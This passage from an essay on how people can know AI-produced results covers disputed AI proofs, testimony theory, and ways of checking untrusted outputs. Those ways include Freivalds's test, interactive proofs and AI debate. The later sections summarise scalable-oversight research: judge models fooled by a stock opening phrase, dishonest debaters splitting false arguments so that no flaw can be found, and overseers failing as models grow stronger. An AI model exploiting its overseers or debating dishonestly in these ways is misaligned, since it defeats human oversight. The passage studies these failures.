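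The committee later explained that it had neither expected nor asked for such an important claim, and thought it had a responsibility to check the claim before distributing it. A reader of Woit's blog objected that OpenAI had already publicised the claim, so the delay did nothing to stop a misleading claim from spreading and only kept other experts from challenging it. This is a good objection, because the committee controlled only the evidence and had no say over the press release.

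According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the five physicists declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, after checking that the formalisation, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem. They published the code but still withheld the 1,147-page written proof, which, they said, "we do not claim to fully understand". They could vouch for the statement of the theorem but relied on Lean to check the reasoning.

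Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) that OpenAI's proof doesn't solve the existence half of the prize problem, which the company claimed it did. The official description of the problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes proofs of "weak existence" by compactness unless other methods establish properties of the limit, and Woit argues that OpenAI's proof is of this excluded kind. Roughly, a compactness argument shows that a series of approximations has a limit without showing much about what the limit is like. For example, an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1 must crowd together somewhere, but knowing this doesn't tell you where.

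The committee judged that the model had satisfied that half. Jaffe is a member, so the committee almost certainly knew about the exclusion. Witten, who isn't on the committee, called the proof a "very important milestone". Neither fact resolves Woit's objection, which concerns how much the proof establishes about the limit. Running the code again wouldn't help, because the disagreement is about whether its theorem is the one the problem requires.

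Later in November the committee gave way to criticism and released the written proof, along with material on two further theories. One is quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force. OpenAI had described the other as a unified completion of the Standard Model, physicists' main theory of particles. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026), Woit calls the committee's assessments of both "highly incomplete". He also rejects OpenAI's description of the second theory because it lacks the Higgs field that the Standard Model needs.

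### Who knew what, and on whose word

The table shows how things stood at the end of November.

| Claim | Who had checked it | Who else could know it, and from whom | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Navier–Stokes equations can break down | People who ran the Lean code and read its statement | Other mathematicians and the public, from them | An explanation people could learn from |
| The written Navier–Stokes proof is correct | Nobody, as far as published reports show | Nobody | A full review by specialists |
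| A formalised October result is true | Lean, and anyone who had compared the statement with the claim | Others, from that person | For many results, perhaps such a person |
| An unformalised October result is true | At most a few specialists | Others, from those specialists | A review, for most results |
| The formal Yang–Mills theorem is true | The committee, with Lean | Other mathematicians and the public, from the committee | Little, for this claim alone |
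| That theorem is half of the prize problem | The committee, but Woit disagrees | Hardly anyone outside the field | Agreement on what the problem requires |
| The Riemann Hypothesis is true (Alpöge's proof) | The organisation that develops Lean | Other mathematicians and the public, from the organisation | An explanation people could learn from |

Believing the Navier–Stokes theorem on testimony meets the conditions of almost every account. Hardwig requires the chain of testimony to end with people who have evidence, and it does, because those people ran the code. A member of the public who read NPR's report also had the reasons Fricker requires, since the speakers were mathematicians at well-known universities, and Maynard had no obvious motive to flatter OpenAI, having signed a letter against the AI companies.

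Someone who concluded in September that the *written* proof was correct because Lean had accepted the code was in a worse position, since her evidence concerned a different proof. Even if every line of the paper turns out to be right, she was right by luck, like Wilma when Fred made up his story about Barney and the conference. She had no way to know that the proofs differed until 6 October, and most mathematicians didn't know either.

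The news of the mismatch could then cause the opposite mistake. A reader who saw only that the formulas and the code didn't match might have stopped believing the theorem. The mismatch would have been a defeater for her, so she would have lost her knowledge even though the report was true and the theorem was as secure as before. She could regain that knowledge by learning that the study cast doubt on the paper, not the theorem.

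Even a follower of Reid or Burge should hesitate to accept the unformalised October papers, because OpenAI's own warning is a reason for doubt. A follower of Hume or Fricker would want a record of similar papers that specialists had checked. Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but that expectation isn't such a record, and it would be too weak to give knowledge that any particular paper is correct. On Lackey's view, much depends on how reliable the model actually is on such problems, which nobody could determine on 6 October.

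The accounts differ more about the two weeks when OpenAI and the committee kept all the Yang–Mills evidence private. OpenAI's staff had a formal proof that Lean had accepted. On the communal reading of the assessment requirement, outsiders could therefore perhaps already know the formal theorem from the company's word. But OpenAI was an interested party and hadn't published the statement Lean had checked. A mathematician who wanted reasons of her own had to wait for the code.

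After 10 November a layperson could accept the formal theorem and still doubt that it solved half of the prize problem. On that point she is like Goldman's novice, with qualified people on both sides. The committee includes an author of the problem, but OpenAI chose its members. She can read for herself the sentence that excludes weak existence, but she can't tell whether the proof shows enough about the limit to avoid that exclusion. She won't know who is right until specialists who have studied the 1,147 pages settle that question.

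## Can the assessing be handed to other people or other machines?

A layperson who accepts the formal Yang–Mills theorem on the word of five physicists has left the assessing to them. She can still know the theorem on the communal reading of the assessment requirement, which requires only that someone has assessed the source. But the physicists relied on Lean to check a million lines of reasoning, and most AI outputs come with no formal proof that such a program could check. For those outputs, either a person has to take responsibility for the model or another machine has to do the checking.

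### How people share the work of finding out

Goldberg (2013), in *“Analytic Social Epistemology” and the Epistemic Significance of Other Minds*, compares reading a thermometer with asking someone the temperature. The person you ask may only have looked at a thermometer herself, but you still depend on her to have chosen a good one, read it properly and reported the temperature correctly, so she has done part of the work of finding out. Goldberg says it makes no sense to assign part of that work to the thermometer, which has no judgement.

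People also share the work of assessing sources by certifying experts, refereeing papers, objecting to careless claims, and building instruments and teaching others to use them. Goldberg accepts that a hearer's belief can then be supported by reasons she couldn't give herself. Gerken (2012), in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*, calls one version of this idea the extendedness hypothesis, which holds that the reliability of a hearer's belief depends on the speaker's thinking as well as the hearer's. The hypothesis explains why Wilma knew where Barney was only when Fred did, although her own thinking was the same both times.

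Goldberg first applied the idea to small children, whose caretakers screen what the children hear. *Discrimination and Testimonial Knowledge* (2012) rejects his solution but argues that the problem extends well beyond children. That seems right, since an adult who asks about blood chemistry may be no better at telling good answers from bad ones than a four-year-old is on most topics.

Shieber, in *Toward a Truly Social Epistemology*, asks even less of the individual. His main example is a set of mathematical tables that Gaspard de Prony produced for the French government with nearly 100 workers. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight others turned them into numbers and handed out the sums, and between 60 and 80 people did the sums. Nine-tenths of this last group knew no arithmetic beyond adding and subtracting. Charles Babbage, who described the project in 1832, wrote that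 these workers usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more.

Shieber concludes that an organized group of people can have expertise that its members lack. He therefore rejects the widespread view that a hearer must monitor the particular speaker for signs of reliability, at least unconsciously. An engineer could learn a logarithm from de Prony's tables without knowing anything about who had calculated it.

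The tables do satisfy the communal reading, because de Prony designed the system and the middle group checked the results. Shieber adds that sometimes nobody may know which features of an arrangement make it succeed. Even if people can learn from such an arrangement, someone could still insist that at least one person must have found out *that* it succeeds. Philosophers who write about AI in science are divided over a similar distinction, between knowing that a system works and knowing why.

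### Koskinen's argument

Koskinen starts from the view that scientists need to trust one another. They depend on their colleagues not to invent data or cut corners, and on their colleagues' value judgements, such as how many false alarms to accept to miss fewer tumours. She follows Annette Baier in distinguishing trust from reliance. Only people can betray trust, although a climber may be disappointed if a rope she relies on breaks.

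When scientists use an instrument they don't understand, they trust the people who do. Koskinen argues that they can't do this with opaque AI, because even its developers don't fully understand it. Nor can they trust the system itself as they trust a colleague, because it can't be responsible for anything.

Tom Brown and colleagues showed what can go wrong by designing a small, brightly coloured patch that anyone could print and place in a scene. Programs that classify photographs then labelled the scene a toaster, almost regardless of what else was in it, and nobody was entirely sure why.

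One way to avoid the need for assessment would be to treat a scientist and her AI system as a single knower. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow this for some instruments, but only if the person would notice when something went wrong. Koskinen replies that a scientist would notice if the system called a seagull a toaster, but could easily miss a subtler mistake. Andy Clark drops the condition, pointing out that people don't supervise their own memories either. Koskinen answers that science is stricter than everyday life. A historian doesn't simply accept a witness's recollections, and a scientist can't defend a claim by saying that it came to her. However she arrived at it, she has to offer a justification that others can examine.

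This answer also limits Koskinen's argument, because a proof that people or a proof checker can test meets the same standard even if the model that wrote it is opaque. She accepts a similar point about hypotheses that scientists later test by other means. Her argument is strongest when the output comes with nothing to examine, as when a model classifies an image, or with material that nobody manages to examine, as with many of the unformalised October manuscripts.

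*Of opaque oracles* offers the best reply for these harder cases. It uses AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes, as a counterexample to Koskinen. On this view, people can rely on a system if researchers have shown by experiment that it is reliable for a given purpose, and if others can trust those researchers to have done the tests properly. Science still involves trust, but the trust is in the people who tested the system, and nobody needs to understand everything the system does. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, likewise denies that people need full transparency before they can trust AI-based science.

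The reply is convincing for proteins, and it suits the communal reading well. A biologist who has never tested AlphaFold can rely on those who have. But testers need something to compare the outputs with, which laboratories supplied for proteins. If nobody can read a proof, testers can't check it any better than anyone else can, and they would have to extrapolate from the system's record on easier cases. So the reply shows that a community can assess an opaque system, but not that it can do so for every kind of output.

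*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) defends the bolder position that a scientific community can know something even when it is strongly opaque how anyone arrived at it. It draws on Alexander Bird's view that scientific knowledge belongs to the community and not to individual scientists. This position may correctly describe well-tested systems, but it doesn't explain how a community can find out whether an untested result is true.

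Communities can also fail to keep up the work that made reliance reasonable. Goldberg (2017), in *Epistemically engineered environments*, considers someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock. Most philosophers would say her belief is justified but not knowledge. Goldberg suggests that if she was entitled to expect people to maintain the clock and they didn't, she may lack justification too. He also thinks users may expect to hear about any change in an instrument that affects how they use it. A developer who replaced a model without telling users would violate that expectation.

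### When one model reviews another

Machines already do some of the assessing. Naito cites an estimate that AI systems wrote 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, without human help. Models are fast and cheap enough to read every manuscript that people have no time for, but it is unclear whether their approval is good evidence that a manuscript is reliable.

Coady objected to Hume that a hearer who confirms what Alice said by asking Bill must then find out whether Bill is reliable. Likewise, if a second model approves a proof, the hearer has to know whether that model can recognise a bad one. A third model could review the second, but then someone has to review the third. Naito gives the same reply to the slogan "AI can verify AI", arguing that a verifier which works only with some probability needs verifying itself. Models also tend to share errors, so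 the second model's agreement may not be independent confirmation.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe several such methods. A developer can ask a model the same question many times and keep the most frequent answer, or have one model mark another's work. They object that these methods measure what is going on inside the models, not whether the answer is true. A mistake learned in training will turn up in every sample. Models used as judges also tend to favour longer answers, answers in a certain position on the page, and their own. When researchers asked models for ranges that were 99% certain to contain the right answer, the ranges contained it only about 65% of the time.

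Other experiments from 2025 found crude failures. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that models marking answers against a key often passed an "answer" that was only an opening phrase, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". *Proof or Bluff?* tested models on that year's US mathematical olympiad and found that two models gave the proofs scores up to 20 times higher than human experts did. Newer models are much better at marking, and by the end of the year the best came within a few points of human graders on olympiad-level proofs.

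DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) illustrates both the regress and a way to end it. Experts scored a set of proofs, and DeepSeek trained a model to predict the scores and list each proof's errors. The model could score a bad proof correctly while inventing the errors, so DeepSeek trained a second model to check whether the listed errors were real. The average quality of the first model's reports then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the second model judged that quality, so the figure alone is only one model's assessment of another. The better evidence is that people had scored the original proofs and later compared some of the automatic labels with experts' judgements.

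A chain of reviewers can therefore support a belief if someone has tested a link in it against something other than a model's judgment. One easy way is to insert errors into correct proofs and count how many the reviewing model finds. People know where they inserted an error even if they couldn't have found it in a finished proof, so they can test a reviewer that is better than they are at finding errors. Suppose the reviewer approves 95% of correct proofs but also 30% of faulty ones. If half of all proofs are correct, one that the reviewer approves has about a 76% chance of being correct. This estimate may be too high, because the errors a model makes when it writes a proof may be harder to spot than those people think of inserting.

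Liu and colleagues want people to record which pieces of a model's reasoning they have checked, and within what limits, in files that others can reuse. This would save others from repeating the same checks, which is the main advantage of communal assessment. It can't help with reasoning that no person can check.

### Testing a product without repeating the multiplication

Babbage mentions that de Prony's middle group could verify the sums without repeating them, or even looking at all of them. A table of squares shows how such a check can work. Starting from 1, a clerk adds 3, 5, 7 and so on to get 4, 9, 16 and the rest. If he makes one slip, every later entry will be wrong by the same amount. So a mathematician who sees that the hundredth entry is 10,000 can be fairly sure that the first hundred are right, unless two slips have cancelled out.

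In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a more powerful test of this kind, which checks the multiplication of matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each by the usual method takes a billion multiplications. Suppose a powerful but untrusted computer gives C as the product of two matrices, A and B. The checker picks a random list of 0s and 1s, called r. She multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and she also multiplies C by r. If C is the product of A and B, the two answers must be the same.

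Here is a small case, in which semicolons separate the rows:

- A = (1 2; 3 4)
- B = (5 6; 7 8)
- Claimed product C = (19 22; 43 51)

The last number should be 50. There are four possible choices of r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fail |

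A checker who picks r at random will therefore expose the mistake half the time. Freivalds's test does at least this well against any wrong product of any size. If C is wrong, the difference D between the true product and C has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. Row i of Dr is a sum in which that entry is multiplied by the jth number in r. If the other numbers in r stay fixed, changing the jth from 0 to 1 changes the sum by the nonzero entry. The sum can't be zero both times, so at least one of the two choices reveals the error.

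A wrong product therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and passes all of 20 independent rounds with probability at most (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. For the tables with 1,000 rows, 20 rounds take at most 60 million multiplications, about a seventeenth of the original work, and the saving grows with the size of the tables.

The computer's record hardly matters here. Even if only one in every thousand of its products is correct, a product that has passed 20 rounds has only about a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The one precaution is that the checker must choose r after receiving C. If the computer had access to her choice of (1, 0) beforehand, it could put all its mistakes in the second column.

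### Questions that only a competent source can keep answering

Freivalds's test needs only the source's answer, but in an interactive proof the checker also asks the source questions that it could answer reliably only if its claim were true. In a well-known example, a man who can't tell red from green is told by a friend that two balls, which look identical to him, have different colours. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out again and asks her whether he did. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. He can therefore find out that the colours differ without seeing the difference or assuming that she is honest.

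Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1980s, and in 1990 Adi Shamir, building on other people's work, proved which questions it can settle. A checker with modest computing power can settle any question in a class called PSPACE by questioning a source with unlimited computing power. PSPACE contains the questions a computer could answer, however long it took, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One example is which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. Working this out may take far longer than any person has, but the checker needs only a manageable exchange with the source.

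In the early 1990s, computer scientists proved a related result about written proofs. Checking a few random steps of a long proof will usually miss a single bad one, but they showed how to rewrite a formal proof so that any fault affects much of the text. If the statement has no proof of the permitted length, a checker who reads a few randomly chosen symbols of a supposed rewritten proof will find a fault at least half the time, and she can repeat the test to improve her chances.

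All these methods need an exact question. Shamir's checker turns the question into algebra before the questioning starts, and a proof has to be formal before it can be rewritten. The methods could save a great deal of time in checking Alpöge's 17 million lines, although running Lean's checker on them was already feasible. They can't be applied directly to a long argument in prose, or used to check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

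### Debate between AI systems

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that a second AI system could take the place of the algebra. Two systems, which the developer trains to win, take turns making short statements for different answers, and a human judge decides which was more truthful. Irving and his colleagues hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one that survives an able opponent's attack.

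Chess shows how this could help a weak judge. Suppose an expert says that White can force a win from a certain position. A beginner can't examine every line of play, but she can watch two excellent players continue from there. If the claim is true, White wins whatever Black does, and the beginner only has to recognise checkmate. Similarly, a critic of a 1,147-page proof can point to a single step, and the proof's defender can break that step into smaller ones until the judge can check one herself.

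Irving and colleagues proved that if both sides play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can settle any question in PSPACE by debate. If she could only check a single written argument, she could settle only questions in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class. Shamir's checker can also settle any question in PSPACE, and with only one source, but she needs algebra and coin tosses. A debate judge needs only to understand the last few statements, so people can at least try the method on questions in ordinary language. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy for such questions, not as a guarantee.

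Confirming an objection is often easier than finding one. In the Navier–Stokes case, specialists needed two weeks to discover that the paper and the code didn't match, but anyone could then compare the two inequalities. If the critic raises no objection, the judge has to consider how good the critic is. If half of all proofs are faulty and the critic would expose 90% of those, a proof that survives has about a 91% chance of being correct. If the critic would expose only half of the faulty ones, the chance falls to about 67%.

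### What happened in experiments

Irving and colleagues' first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that received only six pixels of each image. The debaters had access to the whole image and took turns choosing those pixels.

In most later experiments, the debaters can read a long story, while the judge sees only a question about it, two possible answers, the arguments and short quotations from the story. Julian Michael and colleagues used skilled human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), and compared debate with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), with both people and weaker models as judges.

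| Experiment | Judges | Compared with | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | A program that saw six pixels | Randomly chosen pixels | 59.4% | 88.9% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | One adviser | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | No help | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Weaker models | No help | 48% | 76% |

These gains are large, but in every case the judge lacked information that the debaters could show her. A mathematician who has all 1,147 pages lacks time and skill instead. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this difference in 2024, using weak models to judge strong ones. Debate again helped when only the debaters could see a text. When the judges had the same information but were less able, as with questions in mathematics and science, debate gave mixed results compared with letting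 the judges answer on their own.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people with strong opinions to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Those who heard two AI systems argue opposite sides were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate than those who heard only one. Even people sceptical of mainstream science moved somewhat towards the right answers. An opposing AI can therefore help even when the judge is biased, though the human judges were still wrong about 30% of the time.

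In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues studied how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system grows. They rated models the way chess players are rated, so a 400-point gap gives the stronger side odds of about ten to one. They then estimated how often a chain of models, each overseeing a somewhat stronger one, would succeed across a gap of that size. The estimate was 51.7% for debate, but about 10% when the overseer had to find a flaw that the stronger model had hidden in a program. The exact numbers matter less than the trend, because they are extrapolated from games between models that are now old. In all four games, the estimated success rate fell as the overseen system became stronger.

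### Where these methods stop

Debate depends on the judge eventually being able to settle something. She can settle whether a step follows by a stated rule by checking it against the rule. But when two models disagree about whether OpenAI's theorem captures what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory, breaking up the question may only produce smaller questions of interpretation. Naito adds that a reviewer often has to work out what kind of statement she is reading before she can choose a standard for it, since a calculation has to be correct but a conjecture only has to be plausible.

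Judges also make systematic errors, and training debaters to win can reward whatever exploits those errors, just as training on people's approval can. Repeating Freivalds's test makes a wrong verdict less likely because the checker's coin tosses are independent. Repeating a debate doesn't help in the same way, because a judge who finds a fallacy persuasive once will probably find it persuasive again.

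The assumption of perfect play causes a subtler problem, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020. A dishonest debater can divide a false argument into so many plausible parts that nobody, including its opponent, can find the faulty one. The opponent can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, but someone could say the same about a long argument that is correct. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate that avoids this problem if, roughly, the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in how probable the parts are. Long deductions seem to fit this condition badly, because one false step among thousands can invalidate them.

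Developers also can't be sure that training produces honest debaters. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, sets out four things developers would have to establish: that the system has become good at debating, that success in debate implies it is mostly honest, that it stays mostly honest once people use it, and that what they use it for can tolerate occasional errors. The last condition could hold for a research assistant that suggests experiments, since one bad suggestion does little harm, but not for a proof that other mathematicians will build on.

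### Assessing the source or checking the content?

Freivalds's test checks the matrix product itself. If the product passes, it is almost certainly right, whether the numbers came from a computer, a notorious liar or a random guess, so the checker isn't taking the computer's word for it. She could also use the results of a thousand such tests to judge how reliable the computer is, but that is a separate use of them.

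The man with the two balls is, in a sense, testing his friend's eyesight. On Fricker's definition, a speaker is competent if she would be right on the point in question, and his test checks this. But he doesn't need to generalise from her past successes or assume that she is sincere. Nobody could keep passing if the balls had the same colour, so her answers are evidence about the balls themselves. An interactive proof uses the source's behaviour in this way to check what the source claims.

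A debate combines checking content with assessing sources. The judge checks the content of the step that the debaters end up arguing about. She accepts the other steps because an able opponent, trained to attack them, did not challenge them. For those steps she relies on the opponent's competence and on the rules that reward it for finding mistakes, much as a newspaper reader relies on rival newspapers to expose a false story. This reliance is a way of assessing sources, and it requires someone to have tested how well the arrangement works.

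A review by another model is only more testimony if nobody checks the reasons for it. People then need to assess the reviewer's reliability instead of the author's, and they have done so only if they have tested the reviewer.

These answers affect different parts of the argument about outputs beyond human review. If a person can run Freivalds's test on an output, the output wasn't beyond review, even though she could never have produced it or repeated the work. If she relies on a debate or on a tested reviewer, then, contrary to premise 2, she has grounds for thinking a source reliable even though she can't review what it wrote. Those grounds may still be weak. A judge who has checked one step of a 10,000-step proof has to accept the other 9,999 because the critic didn't object to them.
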